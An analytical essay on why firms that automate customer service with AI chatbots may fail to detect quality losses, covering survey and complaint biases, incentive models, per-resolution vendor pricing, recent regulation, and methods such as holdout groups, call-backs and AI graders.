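The other influential survey of the 1970s was the 1976 White House study by Technical Assistance Research Programs (TARP). *When Will We Ever Learn* (Grainer, Broetzmann and Beinhacker, 2017) reports that interviewers visited 2,513 households. Companies took most notice of the finding that people who had complained and were dissatisfied with the response were still nine percentage points more loyal to the brand than people who had not complained about their problem. Many companies concluded that they would benefit from inviting complaints. But loyal customers may just be more likely to complain, as Hirschman's theory would predict. In follow-up surveys from 2003 to 2015, dissatisfied complainers were less loyal than those who had not complained.

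Those follow-ups are the National Customer Rage surveys, run by Customer Care Measurement & Consulting (CCMC), a consultancy that sells advice on handling complaints. In CCMC's *Key Findings & Implications from the 2020 National Customer Rage Study* (2020), 72% of households with a problem had complained about their most serious one. The share was far lower in *Consumer Complaint Behavior in Multiple Countries* (Goodman and Hatanaka, 2017), which surveyed customers of a Japanese utility, an American financial firm and a Bolivian telecoms company. Between 22% and 41% of those customers had complained about their most serious problem. The others usually said that complaining would do no good or was too much trouble, or that they feared conflict.

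The figures probably differ partly because the Rage survey asks about the worst problem a household had with any purchase that year, which might be a faulty car. The worst problem with a single utility is often less serious. The lower figures are therefore likely to be a better guide to ordinary service failures, and the higher one to severe failures that customers recognise.

The 2020 survey also suggests that customers who don't come back have not always had their problem solved. Of the people who complained, 28% contacted the company only once, and just 43% of these were fully satisfied with what it did. So about 16% of all complainers were less than fully satisfied but did not contact the company again. Some may have accepted a partial solution, but a firm that relied on repeat contacts to detect failures would count all of them as successes.

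CCMC's *2025 National Customer Rage Study* (2025) reports that 77% of Americans had a problem with a product or service in the past year and that 68% found it an effort to complain. The summary does not give the share who complained. Of those who did, 40% were fully satisfied with the outcome, the highest level so far. Complainers who called themselves upper class were nearly twice as satisfied as the rest. According to AZ Big Media's *Customer rage hits record levels, ASU research shows* (2025), 45% of complainers mainly used email, chat or other digital channels, and 33% mainly used the phone.

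A complaint count is hard to interpret even if the firm logs every complaint. Halstead (1990, *Variations in Consumer Postpurchase Responses*) notes that dissatisfaction typically explains only 15% of the variation in whether people complain. The count can also rise because complaining has become easier. John Goodman, who co-founded TARP and later joined CCMC, told Doran in 2020 that people were complaining more, and guessed that better digital options were one reason. People who would never have waited on hold might therefore complain through a chat window.

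### Where "one in 26" comes from

Customer service trainers often say that only one unhappy customer in 26 complains, or that 96% never do. Relias Media's *Ten reasons to implement a service recovery program* includes the 96% figure in a list of facts for training health-care staff.

The likely source is a line in *Consumer Relation Facts for Business*, an undated fact sheet from the US Office of Consumer Affairs. It states that for every complaint to headquarters, another 26 consumers have problems. Those 26 make up 96% of the 27 people with a problem. But the statement counts only complaints that reach headquarters, so the 26 would include anyone who complained only to a shop assistant or a phone agent. The fact sheet credits TARP but doesn't name a study, so readers can't check when TARP collected the data or which industries they cover.

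The 96% could also have come from another TARP figure. GlobalSpec's *Customer Service Training* quotes Goodman as saying in 1999 that, for cheap items, 96% of the customers who complain to frontline staff take the matter no further.

Another TARP finding has been repeated without its qualifications. Trainers often say that angry customers tell ten people about a bad experience. Toister Solutions' *Are Bogus Customer Service Stories Hurting Your Cred?* traces this claim to a 1980 study for Coca-Cola, which examined only people who had complained.

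A manager who uses "one in 26" to estimate hidden problems could be badly wrong. One hundred complaints imply about 140 problems at the complaint rate in the 2020 Rage survey, about 450 at the lowest rate in Goodman and Hatanaka's studies, and 2,700 under the head-office rule. No single multiplier suits every firm, and none accounts for customers who don't know they have a problem.

### Who is asked, who answers and when

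Surveys can reach people who would never complain, but only if the firm asks them. If a survey appears only after a chat ends normally, it misses customers who close the window in frustration or lose the connection. A firm may also leave out a whole channel, as the US Social Security Administration did when it offered no survey to callers who dealt only with automation.

Most customers who receive a survey ignore it. Goodman and Hatanaka's emailed surveys had response rates of 10–30%, and surveys sent after routine calls often do worse. A low response rate makes the average score less precise, but it biases the average only if the people who answer had different experiences from those who didn't.

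There is some evidence that customers' likelihood of answering a survey depends on how their complaint was resolved. *Consumer Satisfaction with the Complaint Resolution Efforts of a U.S. Federal Agency* examined a survey of people who had complained about their banks to the Federal Reserve, and found that response rates varied with whether the complaint had been resolved in the customer's favour. The researchers could detect this because the agency already knew the outcome of each complaint. A firm that relies on a survey to find out whether it solved the problem can't make the same check.

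A survey sent right after a chat can miss failures because customers often can't yet tell whether their problem is solved. A customer who has just heard that a refund is on its way may give 5 out of 5, and that score stays in the average even if the refund never arrives. The best way to measure this effect would be to follow the same customers from the first rating to the final outcome. The 2020 Rage survey offers only indirect evidence. Complainers made an average of 2.9 contacts about their most serious problem, and those with airline problems made 3.5. Only 20% of the airline complaints were resolved on the first contact, so a survey sent after that contact would have reached most of the airline complainers before they knew the outcome.

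The invented firm's AI system shows how these biases can combine. It closes 70,000 contacts each month. In 50,000 of them it solves the problem, in 12,000 the customer wrongly believes the problem is solved and comes back within a week, and in 8,000 the customer gives up. The survey appears only when a chat ends normally, so the customers who give up never see it. One in ten of the other 62,000 answers, and because they all believe they were helped, all 6,200 ratings are good. The firm reports 100% satisfaction, although the AI system solved only 71% of the problems.

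The example is deliberately simplified to separate the biases, which the table does by changing who receives the survey, when they receive it and how many answer. In reality, some customers whose problem was solved would still give a low rating because the chat was tedious, and some of the 12,000 would suspect at once that the answer was wrong.

| Who receives the survey | Who answers | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Reported satisfaction |
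|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers whose chat ended normally, at once | One in ten | 6,200 | 0 | 100% |
| Everyone, at once | One in ten | 6,200 | 800 | 89% |
| Everyone, a week later | One in ten | 5,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| Everyone, a week later | One in ten of the satisfied, one in 20 of the rest | 5,000 | 1,000 | 83% |
| Everyone, a week later | One in ten of the satisfied, one in five of the rest | 5,000 | 4,000 | 56% |

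Surveying everyone lowers the score by 11 points, and waiting a week lowers it by another 18, because by then the 12,000 know their problem was not solved. The last two rows show that even a well-timed survey of everyone can mislead in either direction. If the biases stay the same from month to month, the firm can still learn from the trend. But automation tends to change them, because a new chat window usually brings a new survey with different rules about who receives it.

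More responses would not help. If half of the 62,000 answered instead of a tenth, the firm would have 31,000 good ratings and still no bad ones, so it would be more confident in a wrong figure.

### What staff used to hear

Before automation, a manager could also learn about a fault by word of mouth. For example, an agent takes calls on two consecutive days about a refund form that rejects a valid address. She mentions the problem to a colleague who has heard it too, and one of them tells the supervisor. This can happen without any caller filing a complaint or answering a survey, but somebody has to hear the same problem more than once, recognise it, and have a manager who will listen.

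Suppose the invented firm had 150 service staff and the faulty form led to 600 contacts a month, spread evenly at random. Each agent would hear about the form four times on average, and about nine in ten would hear about it at least twice. Now suppose the AI system closes 540 of those contacts, and the other 60 go to the 75 agents who remain. Only about one agent in five would hear about the form at least twice in a month, and nearly half would never hear about it. The fault would affect as many customers as before, but to the staff it would look like a rare problem.

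The AI system encounters the fault 540 times, but it handles each conversation separately unless the firm has set it up to compare them, so it may apologise and suggest another browser each time. Offshoring had probably already made firms less likely to hear about such faults, since a contractor's agents report to their own employer, which may have little reason to pass on bad news.

The evidence on how much frontline staff know is thin. Goodman told Doran that customers' pain points overlap with employees' frustrations by up to 70%, but did not explain how this was measured. His more useful 1999 figures show that, on average across industries, about half of consumers' complaints went to a frontline person, while only 1–5% of customers complained to a manager or head office. If those proportions are still roughly right, staff hear many complaints that managers learn about only if staff report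 them.

Staff are also an unreliable source. They can't report a wrong answer they believe is right, and agents judged on call length have little time to write up a pattern. An AI system keeps transcripts of all 540 conversations about the form, a far better record than an agent's memory, but the transcripts help only if somebody examines them. Agents, however, notice some things without being asked to look. Commonwealth Bank's staff were still answering the phones, so they could dispute the bank's claim that call numbers were falling.

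## When does a firm have little reason to look?

Bank of America could have tested its fraud filter at very little cost by checking a few dozen of the accounts it had flagged. So firms that could detect a quality loss sometimes miss it because they expect to gain too little from knowing about it.

A firm that cares only about profit will pay to look for a fault when

p × (L − F) > C

Here p is the chance that a fault exists, L is the profit the firm would lose if the fault continued, F is the cost of fixing it, and C is the cost of looking. The formula leaves out customers' losses, which matter to the firm only if they increase L, for instance because customers leave or a court awards them damages.

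Suppose the invented firm thinks there is a one-in-four chance that its AI system wrongly freezes 100 accounts a month, costing each customer $1,000. Ten of the 100 customers leave, and each would have brought the firm $300 in profit. Over a year, the fault would cost customers $1.2 million and the firm $36,000. To have a good chance of finding a case, the firm would need to read 3,000 random transcripts, which would take 500 hours and cost $15,000 at $30 an hour. Even if the fault costs nothing to fix, the expected saving is a quarter of each yearly loss, or $300,000 for customers and $9,000 for the firm. The firm doesn't look because its own saving is less than the cost of the review.

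If the firm knows that the harm would be among customers disputing a payment, it needs to read only 59 transcripts. That costs about $300, so looking is clearly worthwhile. A cheaper method can therefore give a firm a reason to look.

At Bank of America, looking for the fault cost little, but fixing it was expensive because it meant reviewing accounts one by one. When fixing a fault costs more (F) than the firm loses by leaving it alone (L), the firm wouldn't fix it even if it knew about it, so it gains nothing by finding out.

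### The customer on the point of leaving

The economist Michael Spence argued in 1975 that a monopoly's prices don't reflect how much quality is worth to the customers who would have stayed anyway. Suppose all customers pay the same price for the same service. If the firm improves the service slightly, it can raise the price only by what the improvement is worth to the marginal customer, who is on the verge of leaving. If it raises the price by more, that customer will leave.

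Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, writes this as two conditions. Let v(s, θ) be the most that customer θ would pay for service of quality s, and c(s) the cost of serving one customer at that quality. Customers are ranked from θ = 0, the least keen, to θ = 1, the keenest, and the firm serves the keenest share q of them.

Monopolist: ∂v/∂s for the marginal customer (θ = 1 − q) = c′(s)

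Social optimum: average of ∂v/∂s over all customers served = c′(s)

In both cases, quality should rise until a little more of it costs as much as it is worth, but the cases differ in whose valuation determines that worth.

Suppose a phone company with 1,000 customers could improve its help desk for $4 per customer a month. The average customer would value this at $6, but the marginal customer, who rarely calls, would value it at $1. The company could raise its price by only $1 without losing marginal customers, so it would lose $3,000 a month on the improvement. It therefore leaves the help desk as it is, even though the improvement would be worth $6,000 a month to customers and cost $4,000.

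A firm has good reason to study customers who cancel, but much less reason to study those who stay because they would find it hard to switch. These customers are rarely about to leave, so a worse help desk can waste many hours of their time and cost the firm almost nothing.

This result doesn't always hold. If all customers value quality equally, the monopolist chooses the right level, and if the marginal customer values it more than the average one, the monopolist sets it too high. A monopolist also tends to serve fewer people than is socially optimal, and they may be the ones who value quality most. In a simple case where v = θs and c = s²/2, the monopolist serves one-third of customers instead of the optimal two-thirds, but provides the optimal quality. The model also assumes that customers can judge the service. When they can't, even the marginal customer won't pay more for a correct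 answer than for a confident wrong one, so the firm has even less reason to find out which it is giving.

### Rewards for what is counted

The people in a firm who could find a loss respond to their own rewards, which Spence left out by treating the firm as a single decision-maker. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker who divides effort between work the employer can measure and work it can't. In one of their examples, a teacher paid a bonus for test scores may drill pupils in basic skills and neglect their curiosity. A phone agent paid a bonus for closing calls may likewise stop checking answers.

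When the measurement is exact, their formula for the best bonus simplifies to

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the employer, B₂ is what one more unit of unmeasured work is worth, and d is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. Suppose one more closed call is worth $3 (B₁), a careful check is worth $5 (B₂), and the agent skips one check for every two extra calls (d = 0.5). The best bonus is $3 − 0.5 × $5, or 50 cents a call. If a check is worth $6 instead, the best bonus is zero.

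Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved the stronger result that an employer sometimes does best to pay a fixed wage, even if it can measure part of the work perfectly. This holds when the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, workers can shift effort freely between the measured and unmeasured work, and they will do a reasonable amount for a fixed wage. Any bonus for the measured work would then draw all of their effort to it.

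This advice is for an employer who values the unmeasured work, so it doesn't explain why an employer would neglect that work. But an employer who underestimates the value of a careful check will set the bonus too high, which will improve the measured figures. The Canada Revenue Agency seems to have made this mistake when it gave call length and schedules far more weight than accuracy.

### Vendors paid per resolution

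An AI vendor paid per resolution is in much the same position as that worker. It gets paid when a conversation ends in a way that counts as solved, usually with no check on whether the problem stayed solved. The vendor can earn more by improving the answers or by making it awkward for customers to ask for a person.

Under the published terms for Fin, which counts a day's silence after an answer as success, only some transfers to staff cost the vendor money. The vendor charges the same $0.99 when the AI agent completes a procedure that the client has designed to end with a transfer, but nothing when a customer asks for a person. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page for Intercom users, describes an exception. If the client has set Fin to collect information before a transfer, and a customer who asked for a person goes quiet without supplying it, the conversation still counts as resolved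 and the client pays.

A rule like Fin's would count 67,000 resolutions a month at the invented firm, and the vendor would charge $66,330 for them. About a quarter of that, $16,830, would come from 17,000 cases in which the problem was not solved, so a vendor that developed a better test for false resolutions would cut its own income. The terms don't show that any vendor exploits this incentive. Fin even advises clients to set rules that send frustrated customers to staff, which lowers its fees.

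The main argument for paying vendors per resolution is that the alternatives can be worse. A vendor paid per conversation earns as much from a failure as from a success, and earns again when the customer comes back. One paid a flat licence fee earns the same either way until the contract is up for renewal. A vendor paid per resolution at least earns nothing from a failure that ends with the customer demanding a person, and it bears part of the risk that the product doesn't work. Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* argues for this pricing on the grounds that it ties Intercom's success to its clients' results. But it describes the fee as payable only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, which is stricter than Fin's current terms.

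Clients can also look up every conversation they paid for, and they have a financial reason to do so. Under Fin's terms, a client would not get a refund for customers who silently gave up, but it would be in a good position to negotiate if it could show that a quarter of its resolutions were false.

Some vendors charge fees closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's fixed wage. Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, interviewed executives and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs help desks for universities. Its clients pay for the engineers who train the chatbot but pay nothing per request. The company therefore has no reason to inflate its count of resolutions, but it also has less to gain from improving the chatbot once clients have paid for the training.

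Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality carefully. A firm could similarly require its AI vendor to refund the fee for any customer who contacts the firm again about the same problem, by any route, within, say, 30 days. That would cover most of the 12,000 customers who come back to the invented firm, but not the 8,000 who give up.

### When giving up saves the firm money

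Besides gaining little from finding a quality loss, a firm may profit from the loss itself. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) models a firm with two levels of service staff. The first level can offer only limited redress. To get more, the customer has to take the claim to a manager, which is slow and annoying. Some customers decide that the refund isn't worth the trouble, and the firm keeps the money.

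Suppose a firm owes 1,000 customers $50 each, and 400 of them give up after the first call. The firm saves $20,000. If 40 of those 400 switch to a competitor, and each would have brought in $300 in profit, the firm loses $12,000 and is still $8,000 ahead. If 80 switch, it loses $24,000, which is more than it saved. Whether the firm comes out ahead therefore depends on how many customers leave, and so on whether they have a competitor to switch to.

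Dukes and Zhu examined incentives at more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel, according to *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an account of the same research. An Indian call centre working for a seller of language courses forbade its first-level agents to give refunds. Callers who insisted on a refund had to phone the American headquarters during its business hours.

A legitimate reason for such obstacles is that some claims are false. A customer who has to bring a laptop to the shop to show that it is broken can't easily lie about it. But waiting on hold tests patience rather than whether the claim is true, so an honest person with two jobs may give up while a persistent fraudster gets paid. Dukes and Zhu also argue that groups for whom complaining is more of a burden will receive smaller refunds on average.

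A chatbot can serve as the first level of customer service. *Why Bad Customer Service Is Probably Here to Stay* (2019), by Dukes and Zhu, describes systems that use a caller's tone and pace to assess whether he is angry enough to leave, and transfer him to an experienced person only if he is. Such a system would screen each call for Spence's marginal customer.

The model shows that this design can be profitable, but not how many firms use it for that reason. Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* reports that the two researchers behind the model relied on anecdotes and published reports and did not measure service across industries. Fortune (2024) offers a milder explanation, that many companies just want to provide service cheaply and bad service often results. The two motives are hard to tell apart from outside, because both lead a firm to put the cheapest option first. But if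 firms were given a free list of customers who had given up on valid claims, one that only wanted to save on wages might well pay those customers, whereas one that relied on their giving up would not want the list.

### Competition, reputation and changes of mind

A firm has more reason to look for quality loss when customers can easily leave, because the loss then costs it more. According to RetailWire, Zhu said that businesses competing for market share often place a high value on service. Dukes and Zhu point out that Americans complain most about airlines, cable, internet and phone companies, where competition is often weak. That fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, since people also depend on these services constantly and a lot can go wrong with them.

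A firm with only a few competitors may still have little reason to look. Dukes told Financial History (2024) that if one of a handful of large firms moves all its phone service to chatbots to save on labour, the others have an incentive to follow. Dissatisfied customers would then find chatbots at the other firms too. Competition also protects only the aspects of service that customers can compare. Few people choose a bank by how it handles accounts frozen by mistake, because hardly anyone expects it to happen to them.

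Automation can raise quality where customers do respond to service. Dada and colleagues modelled a firm that chooses how many staff to employ, how well to train a chatbot, and how long staff should work on a problem before passing it on. In some of their numerical examples, adding the chatbot didn't reduce staffing, and the most profitable policy for staff served customers better than before. But customers in the model choose between the chatbot and staff using performance figures that the firm announces, so the firm has no such reason to improve anything those figures leave out.

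Reputation can give a firm a reason to look for faults when competition doesn't, as it did at Cursor. That reason is strongest when a fault affects many people in the same way, or when the people affected are worth a lot to the firm, as Dell's business customers were. But *Why is customer service so bad?* notes that United Airlines lost no noticeable market share after staff had a passenger dragged off a plane in 2017, even though people around the world saw the video. A customer wrongly refused a $50 refund has much weaker evidence to show the public.

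Several firms have nevertheless looked for losses or admitted them, apparently without being forced to. Klarna's chief executive admitted to "lower quality", Alibaba's employees helped publish the unflattering results of a trial, and T-Tech paid reviewers to look for errors.

The profit condition can explain each of these cases. Klarna may have expected good human service to attract customers, and Alibaba and T-Tech wanted to know whether their products worked before relying on them. But if every voluntary check counts as a search for profit, no evidence could refute the theory. It is more useful as a prediction that firms will look for faults that drive away profitable customers before faults that hurt people who can't leave. The published cases are too few and too unrepresentative to test this prediction. Some managers will also pay to find harm to customers because they don't want to cause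 it.

### How law can supply a reason or a signal

The law can give firms a reason to look by making them pay when customers are harmed. Bank of America, for example, had to pay fines and compensation after the harm had occurred. Such penalties encourage firms to look only if they cover harm a firm should have known about as well as harm it recorded, because otherwise a firm could lower its risk by keeping no records.

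Law can also require a signal, such as a measurement or a way for customers to be heard. Choosing the right standard is hard because, as Spence pointed out, a regulator needs to know what quality is worth to the average customer, which market prices don't reveal. Three recent rules take different approaches.

California's right to reach a person within 15 minutes, or by appointment within one business day, begins on 1 January 2027 and requires only a good-faith effort. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), also requires the business to try to keep each later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. This is better than the IRS's practice of counting each queue after a transfer as a new wait.

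The right to ask for a person should expose some failures that the firm would otherwise miss, because customers who would have given up on the chatbot can use it. A firm that wants to show good faith will probably count and time those requests. But the statute doesn't require it to record or publish anything, and a customer who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask for a person.

Enforcement also looks weak. Only public prosecutors can sue, and the penalty is at most $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so the law will change little unless prosecutors can count many violations at once. A company can also show good faith simply by having "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance.

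In CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter opposing an earlier draft of the bill, business groups warned that it would raise costs and might make service worse. The warning about service has some basis, because the 15-minute limit doesn't apply to emails, web forms or voicemail. A firm could meet the limit by moving staff away from those channels, much as the IRS let letters pile up while it answered phones.

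Spain's Law 10/2025 applies to large companies and to providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms. Firms have until late December 2026 to adapt. The law sets a standard of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average, bars firms from relying on automated answering alone, and sets deadlines for dealing with complaints. Firms must also measure their service and have the measurements audited.

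The audit is the main advantage over California's law because it lets an outsider check how a firm counts its calls. It should expose tricks such as recording a callback as a wait of zero, but not quick wrong answers. A firm could also meet the 95% standard while the remaining callers waited an hour, and the complaint deadlines help only people who complain.

In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has applied since July 2023 to banks, insurers and other financial firms that serve consumers. Firms must monitor the outcomes their customers get, check whether any group fares worse than others, and act if it does. Each firm's board must review the results at least once a year.

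This rule comes closest of the three to requiring firms to look for hidden losses. At the invented firm, the frozen accounts are concentrated among disputed payments, so a breakdown by type of problem would make them hard to miss. The duty also covers customers who never complain or ask for a person.

The results depend on which customer groups and outcomes the firm chooses to measure. A bank that doesn't record how its callers speak can't tell whether its voice system fails people with certain accents. If it counts every closed chat as a good outcome, it will report good outcomes for every group, even when customers' problems weren't solved. The results go to the board, and to the regulator on request, but the firm doesn't have to publish them, so customers and researchers can't check its choices.

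## Which methods find a loss that the usual figures miss?

A firm that a regulator requires to look for harm still needs a way to find it. The methods range from phoning a few hundred customers to having an AI read every transcript. Tannenbaum reported that sales chats cost $3.40 each with staff and $0.06 with AI. At those costs, the invented firm saves about $234,000 a month on the 70,000 contacts its AI system closes, and it can weigh the cost of each method against that saving.

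### Keeping some customers with people

To learn whether people would have served its customers better, a firm can send a random 5% of customers straight to staff as a human comparison group, then compare their outcomes with everyone else's. The firm should randomize by customer rather than by contact, so that returning customers stay in the same group. When the AI system passes a contact to staff, the firm should still count it in the AI group's results, because removing these contacts would leave that group with the easier cases.

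For two groups of equal size, a common approximation gives the number of contacts needed in each:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the average rate of the outcome across the two groups, and d is the difference the firm wants to detect. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the firm an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

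If 12% of contacts in the human group and 14% in the AI group lead to a repeat contact, then p is 0.13, d is 0.02, and each group needs about 4,500 contacts. The invented firm's human group receives 5,000 a month, so one month is enough. Because the AI group is 19 times as large, the human group needs only about 2,400 contacts.

Rare serious harm takes far more contacts to detect. With equal groups, detecting a rise from 0.05% to 0.1% takes about 48,000 contacts in each. The large AI group again reduces the number needed in the human group, here to about 25,000, but collecting that many still takes five months. By then the AI system would have seriously harmed about 240 more customers than staff would have.

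Staff would handle 3,500 contacts a month that the AI system would otherwise have closed, at an extra cost of about $12,000. The comparison would also miss errors that the AI system and the staff both make, such as giving the same wrong answer about a tax form.

Online firms often keep a similar "holdout" group of users who never receive new features, according to *Network Experiments with Edge Treatments and Node Outcomes* (2026). But *SQR* (2018), which describes a method for releasing features in stages, says that most such groups run for a long time and end without anyone learning anything from them. A firm should therefore decide in advance which outcomes to compare, when to compare them, and how large a loss it would accept.

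A firm also has to decide how long to keep its comparison group. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from online platforms and universities. Typical experiments at the platforms last from three days to three months, and the experts agreed that short and long experiments usually show effects in the same direction. At Netflix, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the one made after two months in 95% of experiments.

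Changes to quality are one of the exceptions. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its quality signals, such as one against clickbait. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. Activity on a social network doesn't measure whether a problem was solved, but a help desk could see the same reversal if customers take months to notice bad answers or to lose patience.

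A comparison between AI and staff is hard to interpret when customers aren't randomly assigned to one or the other. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank. Four had net promoter scores about one to ten points below those of expert staff, and the fifth, which handles debt management, was 24 points below. But staff take over conversations that the AI agents can't handle, so staff probably get harder cases and the real gaps may be larger. Nubank also runs randomised tests, starting each new version on 1–5% of traffic, but these compare new AI versions with older ones rather than with staff.

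### Following customers after the contact

A human comparison group can reveal a loss only in the outcomes the firm records. The firm can link repeat contacts across channels by matching account, phone number or email address. At the invented firm, this would help identify the 9,000 returning customers a month who don't go back to the original chat. The matching is mostly a one-off cost, but it fails when people call from a relative's phone or chat without logging in.

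A firm can check whether contacts have moved to other channels even without matching individuals. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, closed its helpline for Self Assessment tax returns for three months in summer 2023 and sent callers to its website and chatbot. In the same period a year earlier, the system had routed 864,000 calls on that line to staff. HMRC (2024) estimated that the closure led to about 357,000 contacts with staff by other routes, including 216,000 more webchats and 106,000 more calls to a technical helpdesk. A manager who looked only at the closed line would have overestimated the reduction in contacts with staff by about 70%.

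HMRC also checked whether people filed and paid on time, and found no evidence that the closure had done harm. This check is a better test than a satisfaction survey because it covers people who don't answer surveys, but it doesn't show whether the returns were correct.

In its evaluation, HMRC could not follow customers whom the chatbot sent to other web pages, so it didn't know whether they had found an answer. It offered its webchat survey only to people who reached an adviser, which left out about a quarter of those who asked for one through the chatbot. LITRG, which campaigns on tax for people on low incomes, pointed out in *self assessment phone line closure disappointing not unexpected* that the evaluation didn't mention post, so nobody knew whether some callers had written letters instead. Complaints were of little help in filling these gaps, because HMRC received 660,000 calls to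 the closed line but only 720 complaints about the closure, or about one for every 900 calls.

Matching won't find the people who gave up. Hospitals have the same problem with patients who leave the emergency department before seeing a doctor. Researchers at a hospital in Riyadh phoned such patients within a week to ask why they had left (*Reasons and Features of Patients Who Leave the Emergency Department*). *Patients who leave Emergency Department without being seen or during treatment* examined such patients' later health in the Lazio region of Italy.

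The invented firm knows that 58,000 customers did not come back within a week after the AI system closed their contacts, but it doesn't know which of them gave up. It could phone a random sample of them, ask about facts, such as whether the refund arrived, and check the answers against its own records. If 400 people answered, about 55 would say that they had given up. The firm could then estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 customers give up each month. At 15 minutes a call and $30 an hour, the 400 calls would cost $3,000.

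The main risk is that people who gave up may also be less willing to answer the phone. The Riyadh study included only 300 of the 636 patients who had left. Checking the records of those who don't answer reduces the problem, but anonymous chat visitors leave no account or phone number to follow up.

### Searching where harm is likely

Call-backs are also too few to find harm that affects one customer in 1,000. To find such harm, a firm can read more transcripts from risky topics, such as disputed payments, and from customers more likely to have trouble, such as those who have to repeat themselves to a voice system. It then has to reweight the results, because the sample no longer represents its customers as a whole.

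Suppose the invented firm's reviewers read 300 of the 2,000 contacts about disputed payments and 200 of the other 98,000. They find 15 harmful cases in the first group and none in the second. The raw rate is 15 in 500, or 3%, which would mean 3,000 seriously harmed customers a month. The reweighted estimate is

2,000 × 15/300 + 98,000 × 0/200 = 100 customers

Reading the 500 transcripts takes 83 hours and costs about $2,500. It gives the firm a fair estimate of harm among disputed payments but tells it very little about the other conversations. By the rule of three, the rate of harm in that second group could still be 1.5%, or nearly 1,500 customers. Targeted search works for harm somebody has already thought of, so the firm also needs methods that can find unexpected harm.

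If the AI system can take actions, the firm can also check a list of them, as Bank of America could have done with the accounts its filter flagged.

### Test customers, complaints and staff reports

A firm can find wrong answers that customers believe by having test customers ask questions to which it already knows the answers, as the Canadian auditors did. GAO's *Tax Administration* (1990), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes 14,876 test calls that the IRS made in 1989. The IRS calculated that its staff answered 62.8% accurately, while GAO scored 577 of the calls itself and got 67.2%. GAO also objected when the IRS revised its scoring rules in a way that raised the accuracy rate. Test questions can therefore produce a misleading trend too, unless the firm keeps the same questions and scoring rules or rescores the old calls under the new rules.

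*Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank uses AI-simulated customers to test the agents that handle bank-card problems, generating 100 conversations in under ten minutes. The simulation correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of one agent that had already served real customers. The correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.74, which is weak evidence with only four versions.

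The simulated customers also wrote much more than real ones. Customers wrote 50 words or fewer in 89% of real conversations, but in only 22% of simulated ones. The simulator makes up the bank systems' responses, so a test can't show what the agent's actions would do to a real account. Such tests are good for catching clumsy or wrong answers before launch, but they could easily miss a wrongly frozen account.

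To find faults that nobody thought to test for, the firm should read complaints as well as count them. Three customers who describe the same strange refusal tell it more than a small rise in the total. People also need a way to complain after the contact has ended. The Taxpayer Advocate Service recommended that the IRS create an online form for reporting bad experiences with its phone staff. The IRS declined, saying that it already surveys a sample of callers at the end of their calls, but it said it would study ways to improve feedback.

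Staff could use a button marked "customer had wrong information from the AI" in seconds. In the earlier example of the faulty refund form, 60 contacts a month still reached staff. If staff logged only half of these in one place, a manager would see 30 reports of the same fault. But the firm should not rely on staff alone. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* describes an audit in which about 15% of sampled IRS calls dropped or disconnected, and managers knew of such calls only when employees reported them.

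### AI graders that read every transcript

Human reviewers typically check less than 5% of calls, according to *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), but an AI grader can check them all. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful contacts (90% sensitivity) and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones (98% specificity). The table shows the results if 100 of the invented firm's 100,000 contacts are harmful.

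| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,998 | 2,088 |
| Passed | 10 | 97,902 | 97,912 |

The grader flags 2.1% of contacts, and about 22 of every 23 flags are false, so treating the flagged share as the rate of harm would overstate it about twentyfold. The flags are still useful for choosing which transcripts to read. Reviewers could read all 2,088 flagged transcripts in about 350 hours, for roughly $10,000, and find up to 90 of the 100 cases. Reading transcripts at random for the same time would find about two.

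To estimate the true rate, the firm has to correct for the grader's mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how the rates are related:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

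In the example, this is (0.02088 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.00088 ÷ 0.88, which is 0.1%.

A firm can only estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity, by having people label a sample of contacts. When harm is rare, a tiny error in the specificity makes the estimated rate of harm very inaccurate. If the true specificity is 98% but the firm puts it at 98.1%, the estimated rate of harm doubles to 0.21%, and at 97.9% the estimate falls below zero. To know the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, people would have to label about 75,000 harmless contacts.

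The correction works much better for common faults. If 15% of answers are wrong, the same grader flags 15.2%, and the same error in the specificity changes the estimate by only about 0.1 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and a way to choose which contacts people should label. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula also becomes unstable when the grader is barely better than guessing, because the denominator is close to zero.

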